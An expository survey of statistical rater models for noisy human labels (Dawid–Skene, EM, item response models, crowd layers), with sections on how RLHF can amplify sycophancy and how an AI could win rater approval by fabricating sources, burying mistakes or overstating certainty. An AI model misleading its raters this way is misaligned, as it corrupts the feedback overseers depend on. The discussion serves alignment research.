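# Modelling the raters when AI learns from noisy human labels

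## What a label records and how its making can be modelled

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from human judgments. A developer shows people an answer the system wrote and asks whether it is correct, or shows them two answers and asks which is better, and then trains the system on the replies. Each reply is a label, and the person who gives it is a rater. AI systems can also rate answers, as AI judges. Raters make mistakes, so some labels are wrong. Developers can respond by collecting more labels or hiring better raters. They can also build a rater model, which specifies how likely a given rater is to record each label, depending on what the right label is. They can then use the model to estimate the right label from the recorded ones.

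In the simplest case, raters mark an AI's answers correct or incorrect. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had 475 paid raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' responses to users. They then compared these ratings with gold labels, which come from a more reliable process than ordinary rating and are used to check the raters. In this study, a separate group of high-quality raters supplied the gold labels. An individual rating agreed with the gold label 75.1% of the time. In the remaining cases the rater was wrong or could not decide, even though the questions were factual and raters could research them online.

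### What goes into a single label

When a rater marks an answer "incorrect", the label depends on whether the answer is incorrect, but also on how hard it was to check, how much the rater knows, what the rater could see while judging, and whether the rater was honestly trying.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these influences using a method from survey research and psychological testing, fields that don't assume a recorded answer equals the quantity it is meant to measure. The paper divides a rater's error into three parts, using examples from fact-checking. An ambiguous claim about coffee curing depression misleads every rater alike. A rater who lacks the relevant medical knowledge misjudges a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time, while a rater who has it never does. Through tiredness or distraction, any rater may also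 misjudge once whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then get it right the next time.

The model adds the item's difficulty, the rater's standing tendency and the momentary lapse into a single number, which an S-shaped curve converts into the probability of a correct label. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a lapse of a given size lowers that probability more when it was already near 50% than when the item was easy.

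Chew and colleagues fitted the model to four raters' judgements of whether, in each of 500 sentence pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. Error rates varied more than twice as much between items as between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). Ambiguity had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of a wrong label by about nine, which raises a typical rater's chance of error from roughly 6% to roughly 35%. That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because the team counted a label as wrong when it differed from the consensus and identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of the ratings themselves.

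Labels also depend on what the rater can see. Jain and colleagues gave some raters an AI assistant that had researched the sentence they were rating, and varied how much of its work appeared on the screen. On the sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, raters did best when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. When the screen also showed the assistant's verdict and confidence, they relied on the assistant too much. So a rater's accuracy varies with working conditions, and a label may partly repeat the verdict of an AI assistant.

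The remaining factor is honesty, which includes effort, because raters usually work for pay and a careless label earns as much as a careful one unless somebody checks. In the experiment behind *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 raters each completed nine tasks judging AI answers. Two of the nine had gold labels, and raters who got both right earned a bonus. Those raters were also more accurate on the other seven tasks. They may have tried harder or been better at the task, and gold questions alone can't separate effort from skill.

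### Three treatments of several labels

Because single labels are unreliable, developers often collect several for the same item. Suppose three raters judge an AI answer, and rater A marks it correct while raters B and C mark it incorrect. The developer then has to decide what to train on.

The simplest approach is to treat each label as true and put all three labels into the training data. A system that fits such data well will give the answer a one-in-three chance of being correct. In general, it will learn how often raters say "correct" rather than how often the answer is correct. If raters made mistakes at random a quarter of the time, the system would learn to be 75% sure of plainly correct answers. This does limited harm, since true answers would still get higher probabilities than false ones. Errors that lean in one direction are a more serious problem.

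The developer can instead take the majority and record "incorrect". In the DeepMind study, which had about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority matched the gold label 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single ratings. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Tied votes and sentences with few ratings explain part of the shortfall. The rest is probably because raters tended to go wrong on the same sentences, or because some of the gold labels were wrong.

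Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly assumes raters are equally reliable and judge independently. The outcome can also depend on which raters are included. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

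A developer who fits a rater model does not need to assume that raters are equally good. The developer assumes instead that the answer has an unobserved, or latent, label, which each rater reports with their own error rate. Suppose that A is right 95% of the time and B and C 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the answer had a 50% chance of being correct before anyone judged it. If the answer is correct, the probability that A labels it correct and B and C label it incorrect is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is incorrect, the probability of the same labels is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the answer is correct is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, so the majority was probably wrong.

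The conclusion depends on the error rates. If A's accuracy were below about 69%, the same three labels would support the opposite conclusion. A developer who has gold labels can measure the rates directly. One who doesn't can estimate the rates and the latent labels together from how raters agree and disagree, as the Dawid–Skene model of 1979 does.

A rater model can be pictured as a chain from the item to the latent label, and from the latent label to the recorded label. The first link is what the developer wants the AI to learn, which is which answers are correct. The second link represents the rater, including the rater's mistakes. Anyone who trains directly on raw labels or majority votes in effect assumes that the second link copies the latent label perfectly. In the basic chain, the item affects the recorded label only through the latent label. Fuller models also connect the item directly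 to the recorded label, because a subtle mistake in an answer is easier to miss than a glaring one, even though both make the answer incorrect. These models may also include what the rater saw.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to use the chain. A developer can first infer the latent labels and then train the AI on them as if they were known. Alternatively, the developer can train the AI and the rater model together. The AI predicts the latent label, the rater model converts that into a prediction of what each rater will record, and training reduces the mismatch between the predicted and recorded labels. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), this conversion is perhaps the most common way to use an item's features when learning from many raters' labels.

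The latent label is the unobserved label that the rater model treats as true. It is the same mathematical object whatever it stands for, and no statistical method settles what that is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. When raters mark factual answers, the latent label is whether the answer is true, and the raters give evidence about that. When they mark answers as offensive, the latent label could be the designers' opinion or the public's.

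### How errors in labels become targets of training

The best-known way to use labels to shape an AI's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare its answers, and if several raters judge the same item, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. When the labels are comparisons, training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other one. When the labels instead mark answers as correct or incorrect, the score is an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

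The last step is to train the original language model, now called the policy. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not need to take part in this step because the reward model's scores replace their judgments.

The reward model learns to predict the labels that raters record. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the model predicts their labels well by scoring such answers highly, and more labels from the same raters will only reinforce those high scores. The policy's training then favours answers that score well. According to Lambert, when developers take this training too far, the score tends to keep rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

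Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a bias worse, taking sycophancy to mean agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In their idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities. A modest difference in scores can therefore make sycophancy the policy's normal behaviour. Suppose a policy initially agrees with the user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones. If each point multiplies an answer's weight by 2.7, the share of agreeing answers rises to about 40%. With three times the training pressure, it rises to about 83%.

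Shapira and colleagues tested how common such leans are using factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the mistake became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less frequent on the others. Because the study measured reward models and not the raters behind them, it does not show how much of the lean came from the labels and how much from gaps in the reward models' factual knowledge.

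Some training does not depend on human raters. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, and Lambert describes rapid growth in training on such checks. Developers also use AI judges in place of people, though the exact mix behind the latest models is not public. But many qualities of an answer have no automatic test, and Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

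### Two meanings of manipulation

Either the AI or the raters can manipulate the rating process, but rater manipulation in the strict sense is done by the AI, which wins approval by making raters judge worse, without giving a better answer. It might cite a source that does not exist, bury a mistake in a long derivation, or sound more certain than the evidence justifies. The AI need not intend any of this, since training only has to favour answers that have this effect. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that only looks good.

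Raters can also falsify labels themselves. A dishonest rater is one who labels carelessly for pay, colludes with other raters, or mislabels answers to steer the trained model.

Rater manipulation and rater dishonesty can both put the label "correct" on a wrong answer. In manipulation, the answer misleads a rater who checked it in good faith. A dishonest rater either didn't check or knew the result and recorded something else. The data look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Dismissing a dishonest rater solves that problem, whereas an AI that misled one honest rater may well mislead the replacement.

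Rater models therefore raise two questions for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The first is whether an explicit rater model yields a better training signal than raw labels or majority votes, given that it requires estimating more quantities from the same data and that its assumptions may be false. The second is whether a good rater model helps overseers more than it helps an AI that misleads its raters, and under what conditions. Such a model describes the circumstances in which raters go wrong. Overseers could use that description to notice when an AI is misleading its raters, but the AI could also use it to mislead them more reliably.

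## Estimating each rater's error rates: the Dawid–Skene model and its extensions

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a method for estimating raters' error rates without gold labels. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient and nobody can check who was right. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed one of the original data sets, in which five anaesthetists used the same standard forms to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded the forms three times, several weeks apart.

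### The model and its likelihood

The Dawid–Skene model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater records each label, with one row for each latent label. If AI answers are either correct or incorrect, the table has two rows and two columns. A row of 0.9 and 0.1 for correct answers means that the rater marks 90% of them correct and 10% incorrect. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a rater ignores the items, the rows of the matrix are identical, and that rater's labels have no effect on the inferred labels.

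The model also includes the prevalence of each latent label (the share of items that have it). It assumes conditional independence, which means that given an item's latent label, one rater's error carries no information about another's. Under this assumption, two raters may agree often because both are usually right, but not because the same feature of an item misleads them both.

These assumptions are enough to calculate how probable any set of recorded labels is. For a single item, take each possible latent label in turn, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each rater would record the label they did, and add up the results. Then multiply across items:

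P(all recorded labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave item i, πₖ is the prevalence of latent label k, and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j records l when the latent label is k. This quantity is the likelihood when treated as a function of the unknown prevalences and confusion matrices, and Dawid and Skene looked for the values that maximize it. Raters need not label every item, since the inner product can include only the labels each item received.

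Once the error rates are available, Bayes' rule gives the probability that item i has latent label k, which is proportional to πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ). This calculation overturned the majority in the earlier example of raters A, B and C, and it is quicker using odds. Suppose A is now right 90% of the time and B and C are still right 60% of the time, with both labels equally common. If A votes 1 and the other two vote 0, the odds in favour of 1 are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 0.8.

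In this example each rater is as accurate on true 1s as on true 0s, so the model amounts to a weighted vote. When a rater favors one label, the model also gives that rater's two possible votes different weights. Suppose a lenient rater, D, votes 1 on 95% of true 1s and on 40% of true 0s. A vote of 1 from D multiplies the odds for 1 by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A vote of 0 multiplies the odds for 0 by 0.60/0.05 = 12, because D rarely votes 0 on a true 1. If D joins the three raters above, a vote of 0 lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.8 to 0.25, while a vote of 1 raises it only to 0.90. Weighting D's votes by D's overall accuracy of 77.5% would treat both votes as equally informative.

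Real raters can favour one answer over another. Pullin and colleagues analysed the judgments of five dentists who used X-rays to judge whether each of 3,689 teeth was decayed. According to the fitted model, four of the dentists were very reliable on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones. The fifth dentist alone reported decay on 789 teeth. A majority vote would label all of these healthy, whereas the model weighs the fifth dentist's tendency to raise false alarms against the others' tendency to miss decay.

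A rater's mistakes can be informative if they are regular. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, fitted the model to online workers' labels for the meanings of words in sentences. When a worker chose the most common dictionary sense of "help", the latent label was often a different, specific sense. Unlike a vote count, the model can use that pattern to infer the label.

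### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Inferring the latent labels requires the error rates, and measuring the error rates requires the latent labels. Dawid and Skene dealt with this circularity by using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a provisional label, usually the one that most raters chose.
2. Treat the provisional labels as true, and count how often each rater recorded each label on items of each kind. These proportions are the estimated confusion matrices. The shares of the provisional labels are the estimated prevalences.
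3. Apply Bayes' rule with these estimates to recompute the probability of each latent label on each item.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting items fractionally. An item that has label 1 with probability 0.8 adds 0.8 of an observation to each rater's row for 1 and 0.2 to the row for 0. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

No round lowers the likelihood. Raters A, B and C show how the procedure can overturn the majority votes it starts from. With unlimited data, A would differ from the majority on 18% of items, and B and C on 24% each, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 82%, 76% and 76%. These are too low for A and too high for B and C, because the majority is wrong on 21% of items. When A disagrees with both of the others, these estimates give A's label a 0.31 probability of being correct. That probability rises to 0.41 and 0.45 in the next two rounds and passes 0.5 in the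 sixth. It settles at 0.8, with the estimated accuracies at their true values of 90%, 60% and 60%. This takes several hundred rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

On the anaesthetists' data, the fitted model left almost no doubt about 40 of the 45 patients. The anaesthetists' most common errors were ratings one point off on the scale. Pullin and colleagues got these results by averaging over many plausible sets of error rates. When they used a single best set, the inferred labels were overconfident. They did not rely on EM because, with little data, it often produces error rates of exactly zero, which implies that a rater who never made a certain mistake in the sample never would.

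### Why agreement reveals accuracy

We can estimate raters' accuracy without knowing the right answers because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. In a simple case, the argument takes a few lines.

Suppose that half of the items are truly 1 and half truly 0, that each rater has the same error rate on both labels, and that errors are conditionally independent. Code the votes and the latent labels as +1 and −1. For a rater with accuracy p, define a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a coin flip. This is also the average value of the rater's vote multiplied by the latent label. Now multiply two raters' votes together. The latent label squared is always 1, so the product does not change if each vote is first multiplied by the latent label. By independence, the average of the product is then a(A) × a(B). Because the votes average zero and have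 a variance of one, this average is simply the correlation between the two raters' votes:

r(A,B) = a(A) × a(B)

Three raters give three such equations, which can be solved for each rater:

a(A)² = r(A,B) × r(A,C) / r(B,C)

If the raters' accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their values of *a* are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The correlation is then 0.16 between A's votes and those of each other rater, and 0.04 between the other two raters' votes. An analyst who saw only the votes could compute 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, take the square root to get 0.8, and conclude that A is right 90% of the time.

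Two raters are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. A correlation of 0.16 between them, for example, fits accuracies of 90% and 60% as well as it fits 70% and 70%. Statisticians say the accuracies are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine them uniquely. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about medical observers and illustrates the remedy, a third rater, with three radiologists who evaluated the same patients independently. Three raters also provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns when raters have different error rates on the two labels. The seven unknowns are the six error rates and the prevalence, and the frequencies of the eight possible voting patterns give seven independent numbers. With a fourth rater there are fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, and the developer can use the surplus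 to test whether the model fits.

Developers sometimes fit the model to two raters, with help from gold labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted it to two AI classifiers, using 400 human gold labels to set the starting values for EM and building in an expectation that the classifiers were usually right. With only two raters, many sets of error rates fit the votes equally well, so the estimates must depend heavily on those starting values and expectations.

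Each rater also has to supply enough labels. The weakest correlation in the example, between B and C, is 0.04, and with 1,000 items the typical sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03. If the sample value were 0.07, the formula would put A's accuracy at 80%. If it were 0.02, the formula would give an impossible 107%. Tasks with more than two labels are more demanding, because the standard proofs of identifiability for them rely on how often three raters jointly give each combination of labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that estimating those frequencies reliably normally takes many responses.

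The independence assumption matters because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If raters make the same mistakes on the same items, they will look more accurate than they are. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found many shared mistakes in real data. In one set of photographs, 61% of raters labelled street scenes as "inside city".

### Swapped labels and false peaks

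The formula gives the square of a, so it does not determine its sign. Raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce exactly the same votes as raters with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would if every latent label were reversed. More data cannot distinguish these two cases, so the analyst has to assume that the raters are better than chance on the whole.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, build this assumption into the model by requiring each rater's accuracy on true 1s and accuracy on true 0s to add up to more than 100%. This excludes the reversed solution, but it also excludes any rater who really tends to give wrong answers, so they advise against the restriction when the data may contain both cooperative and adversarial raters. A softer option is a prior, an expectation that the data can override. Pullin and colleagues' software starts each row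 of a confusion matrix with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

If most raters are cooperative, an occasional contrary one does little harm. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a rater with a known accuracy of 30% is exactly as useful as one with 70%, because the best weighting reverses that rater's votes. But when most raters are adversarial, the natural interpretation of the data is that their reversed labels are correct. Han and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

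The likelihood can also have lower peaks, and EM may stop at one of them because it only climbs from where it starts. Chu and colleagues note that the starting point matters a great deal when each rater labels only a small share of the items, as most paid raters do. Starting from majority votes usually leads EM to the highest peak. Developers can also run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, or use gold labels to choose the starting point.

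### Difficult items

The Dawid–Skene model treats all items with the same latent label as equally difficult. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each rater a skill αⱼ and each item an easiness βᵢ, which is always positive:

P(rater j labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ))

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. As easiness approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. A disagreement on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated skill only slightly, while an error on an easy item lowers it more.

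Test designers had long used similar formulas, known as item response models, to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions. In an exam the right answers are known, and for rating tasks they have to be inferred as well. Han and colleagues' most general model does this for two labels:

P(correct) = λᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × S(δᵢ(αⱼ − βᵢ))

S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The model subtracts the item's difficulty, βᵢ, from the rater's skill, αⱼ. A rater's skill can take one value for true 1s and another for true 0s, so the model can still represent lenient and severe raters, as the Dawid–Skene model does. The factor δᵢ controls how sharply the item separates skilled raters from unskilled ones, and λᵢ is the chance of guessing correctly. Setting βᵢ and λᵢ to zero and δᵢ to one for all items gives the Dawid–Skene model.

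Subtracting difficulty, unlike GLAD's multiplication, lets a hard enough item push even a skilled rater's accuracy below 50%, provided the model has no guessing term. That suits items that mislead raters, such as an AI answer with a well-hidden mistake. But the votes alone may not reveal such an item, because if nearly every rater marks a wrong answer as correct, the votes look just like those for an easy item whose answer is right.

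Han and colleagues tested 18 versions of their model on the dentists' ratings. They used each fitted version to simulate new data and checked whether the simulated vote counts resembled the real ones. The Dawid–Skene model failed this check because it could not represent the many teeth that were easy to judge, and so predicted less agreement than the dentists showed. Versions that added item difficulty and kept separate error rates for healthy and decayed teeth reproduced the vote counts much better. They also came closer than the Dawid–Skene model on nearly 200 online workers' judgments of whether one sentence implies another. Because the tests compared vote counts, they show that the Dawid–Skene model describes these raters poorly, but not how many labels it gets wrong as a result.

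### Guessing, and raters with few labels

A full confusion matrix has many numbers to estimate. Each rater has two free error rates when there are two labels and 90 when there are ten.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, reduces the number by assuming that a rater either knows the answer or guesses. With probability cⱼ, rater j reports the latent label. Otherwise the rater picks a label from a personal guessing distribution gⱼ that has nothing to do with the item:

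P(rater j records l, given latent label k) = cⱼ × [1 if l = k, otherwise 0] + (1 − cⱼ) × gⱼ(l)

The lenient rater D fits this description exactly. D knows the answer on 55% of items and, when guessing, votes 1 about 89% of the time. For ten labels, MACE needs ten numbers per rater instead of 90, but it cannot describe raters whose errors depend on the latent label, like the anaesthetists who were usually off by one point.

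Hierarchical models keep the full matrix and let raters with few labels borrow from the rest. Each entry in a rater's matrix begins as a draw from a bell curve that describes the whole population of raters:

bⱼ(k, l) ~ Normal(μ(k, l), σ(k, l)), and θⱼ(k, l) = exp(bⱼ(k, l)) / Σₘ exp(bⱼ(k, m))

The second formula converts the draws into probabilities that add up to one across each row. The model estimates the averages μ and the spreads σ from all raters together. The more the raters differ, the larger σ is, and the more each rater's estimate depends on their own labels rather than on the average. Whatever the size of σ, the estimate for a rater with thousands of labels hardly moves toward the average.

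A simpler calculation shows the effect of such borrowing. Suppose a rater has labelled five items of a certain kind, all correctly. That record alone implies 100% accuracy. Adding eight imaginary ratings at 60% accuracy, as Pullin and colleagues' software does, gives (5 + 4.8) / 13, or about 75%. A hierarchical model instead estimates the number of imaginary ratings and their accuracy from the other raters' labels.

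Raters often label only a few items. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, used data from an online game in which 294 players sorted phrases into four categories. Half of the players had labelled 13 phrases or fewer. The plain Dawid–Skene model estimates a full confusion matrix for each player, which has 12 free error rates when there are four categories, so for these players it has at most about one label per error rate.

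### When the majority vote is just as good

A rater model can improve on the majority vote only for items where it overturns the majority. Raters A, B and C are a favourable case, because their majority is right on 79% of items, while the model, which in effect always follows A, is right on 90%. If all three raters were 75% accurate, the model would always return the majority label, and both methods would be right on 84% of items.

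Differences in rater accuracy don't guarantee better labels than majority vote either. Suppose five raters have accuracies of 80%, 75%, 75%, 70% and 70%, each is equally reliable on both labels, and both labels are equally common. The model weights each vote by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rater's accuracy. The two best raters have a combined weight of 2.49 and the other three have 2.79, so no two raters can outvote the rest and the model always returns the majority label. The developer still gains a probability for each label, which distinguishes a doubtful three-to-two split from a safer one.

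In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates can cancel the advantage. Paun and colleagues compared six models and a majority vote on four data sets, ranging from 177 items with 34 raters to the 5,892 phrases in the online game. Models that described raters individually generally did better than those that did not. But the ones that estimated each rater separately, including the Dawid–Skene model, could overfit, fitting chance patterns in a rater's few labels as if they were stable habits. Hierarchical models reduce that risk, so they are a better default when many raters have given few labels.

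Passonneau and Carpenter's study of word meanings was larger, but its results are harder to interpret. They paid 228 online workers to label about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words, with 20 to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the model gave one label a probability above 99% in at least 80% of the sentences. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for labels from trained students, most of which came from a single student.

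The students' labels, however, matched the workers' most popular choice more often than they matched the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter still preferred the model, partly because the students had agreed poorly among themselves on many words. Without a more reliable standard, we cannot tell which method was more accurate. The 99% probabilities also depend on the assumption that workers' errors are independent given the true label. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates should be wider if workers found the same sentences difficult, which their model did not account for.

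AI judges offer a cleaner test when the right answers are known. Li used benchmarks in which dozens of AI judges choose the better of two answers, and set aside half of the gold labels to measure each judge's reliability. Discarding weak judges sometimes improved raw accuracy, but keeping every judge usually gave better probabilities once Li had also used the gold labels to correct them. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the average penalty for misplaced confidence was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with only the best five. The choice of rater model mattered less, since after the same correction the Dawid–Skene model performed about as well as one that gave each judge a single accuracy.

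The simple vote is therefore a reasonable choice when raters are about equally good, when each item has many independent labels, or when there are too few labels per rater to measure individual reliability. A rater model helps more when a few raters are much better than the rest, or when raters are biased in different directions.

### Severe raters and scores for AI summaries

Many evaluations of AI systems use scores on a scale instead of categories. A rater who gives a 5 where others would give a 6 is not exactly making an error, but an AI system that happens to get severe raters will look worse than it is. Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers, and one of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, an item response model with a term for each rater's severity.

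Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for early research on RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models, along with human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The Rasch model describes the odds of a score of k compared with the next score down:

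log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = summary quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater severity − threshold(k)

An increase of 0.7 in a rater's severity roughly halves the odds of the higher score at each step of the scale. Each rater has their own thresholds, which capture how they use the scale. For example, a rater who rarely gives a 1 or a 7 has widely spaced outer thresholds.

The raters often disagreed. On a standard index of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figure was only 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for accuracy, the highest of the four criteria. These figures are low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. In the fitted model, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale.

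Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking. By raw average, the best AI model was T5, trained on human-written summaries. After adjustment, two models trained with RLHF ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look strong, while unusually harsh raters had made others look weak.

The study's design gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a joint one. Separate fits need not share a zero point, which may explain part of the change in ranking. The researchers had no gold scores to show which ranking was closer to the truth, and they call the work a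 proof of concept. Their results about individual raters seem more reliable than their ranking of systems, since the same few raters stood out as lenient or severe across most of the 19 fits.

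## Training a classifier through a model of its raters

The Dawid–Skene model and its extensions infer each item's latent label from the recorded labels alone, although the item itself, such as the text of an AI answer or the pixels of a scan, also contains evidence about the right label. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) combined the two kinds of evidence in *Learning From Crowds*. They worked on software that judges whether a suspicious region on a medical scan is cancerous. A biopsy usually settles the question, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often rely on labels from several radiologists.

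Their model gives each radiologist one error rate for cancerous regions and one for benign regions, as the Dawid–Skene model does when there are two labels. But Raykar and colleagues replace the prevalence, which is the same for every item, with a classifier's prediction for each item, so the classifier in effect becomes another voter. In the earlier example, where A voted 1 and the less accurate B and C voted 0, the odds in favour of 1 were 4 when both labels were equally common. If a classifier gives the item only a 10% chance of being a 1, the odds fall to 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, or a probability of 31%.

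Estimation still alternates between inferring the latent labels and refitting the rest of the model, which now includes the classifier. Raykar and colleagues report that this joint estimation produced better classifiers and better inferred labels than inferring the labels first and then training on them.

### The crowd layer

This alternation is awkward with neural networks, because each round involves more training. In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2018) point out that if the error rates are updated frequently, each update is based on too little evidence, while training the network to completion in every round takes very long. They propose adding a crowd layer at the end of the network, which holds one matrix per rater. Each matrix converts the network's estimate of the latent label into a prediction of the label that rater recorded, and ordinary network training adjusts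 the network and the matrices together. Afterwards the developer removes the crowd layer and keeps the classifier.

The crowd layer's matrices hold arbitrary weights, which a further step turns into probabilities. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, used proper confusion matrices, which make the calculation easier to follow:

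P(rater j records l on item i) = Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) θⱼ(k, l)

loss = −Σ log P(rater j records yᵢⱼ on item i), summed over all recorded labels

Here xᵢ is the content of item i, fₖ(xᵢ) is the network's probability that the item's latent label is k, and θⱼ is rater j's confusion matrix, as before. Training adjusts the network and the matrices to minimize the loss.

Suppose the network gives an AI answer a 90% chance of being correct, and the lenient rater D judges it. D approves 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so the predicted chance of approval is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. If D approves the answer, the loss is 0.11 and the network hardly changes. If D rejects it, the loss is 2.25 and training changes the network much more, lowering its 90% estimate.

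### Uncertain items and unreliable raters

Suppose that 80% of the labels on a certain kind of AI answer say "correct". The loss is lowest when the predicted share is also 80%, and many combinations of network and raters predict that:

- The network gives these answers an 80% chance of being correct, and the raters never err.
- The network is certain that they are correct, and the raters reject 20% of correct answers.
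- The network gives them a 90% chance, and the raters are right 87.5% of the time.

One in five of these answers is wrong in the first case, and none is wrong in the second. *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) describes the general problem. Multiplying the network's output by an invertible matrix, and every rater's matrix by the inverse of that matrix, leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Adding raters does not by itself remove the ambiguity, because the same change works for all of them.

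Agreement on individual items could help distinguish rater error from a real mixture of right and wrong answers. If the answers are a mixture and the raters are perfect, two raters who judge the same answer always agree. If every answer is right and the raters err independently 20% of the time, they agree on only 68% of answers. Raykar and colleagues' method uses this difference because it calculates the probability of all the labels on an item together. The loss above scores each label separately, so it does not use this difference, but it also does not rely on conditional independence.

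Tanno and colleagues break the tie by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty is a small multiple of the total of the diagonal entries (the trace) of every rater's confusion matrix. Among combinations that fit equally well, training then favours the one with the least accurate raters. In the example, that combination has a network that predicts with 100% probability that the answers are correct, and raters who err 20% of the time.

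Tanno and colleagues proved that assuming the worst about the raters can recover their true confusion matrices, which are the ones with the smallest trace when two conditions hold. The model must match each rater's label frequencies exactly, and, averaged over the raters, each label must be more likely on items that really have it than on items of any other class. In simulations where the second condition failed, the accuracy of their method and two competing ones dropped steeply.

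The theorem also assumes that an item's content determines its label, and Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for truly ambiguous images. If one in five answers of the kind above is wrong and the network cannot tell which, the penalty still attributes the disagreement to the raters, so the resulting classifier is overconfident.

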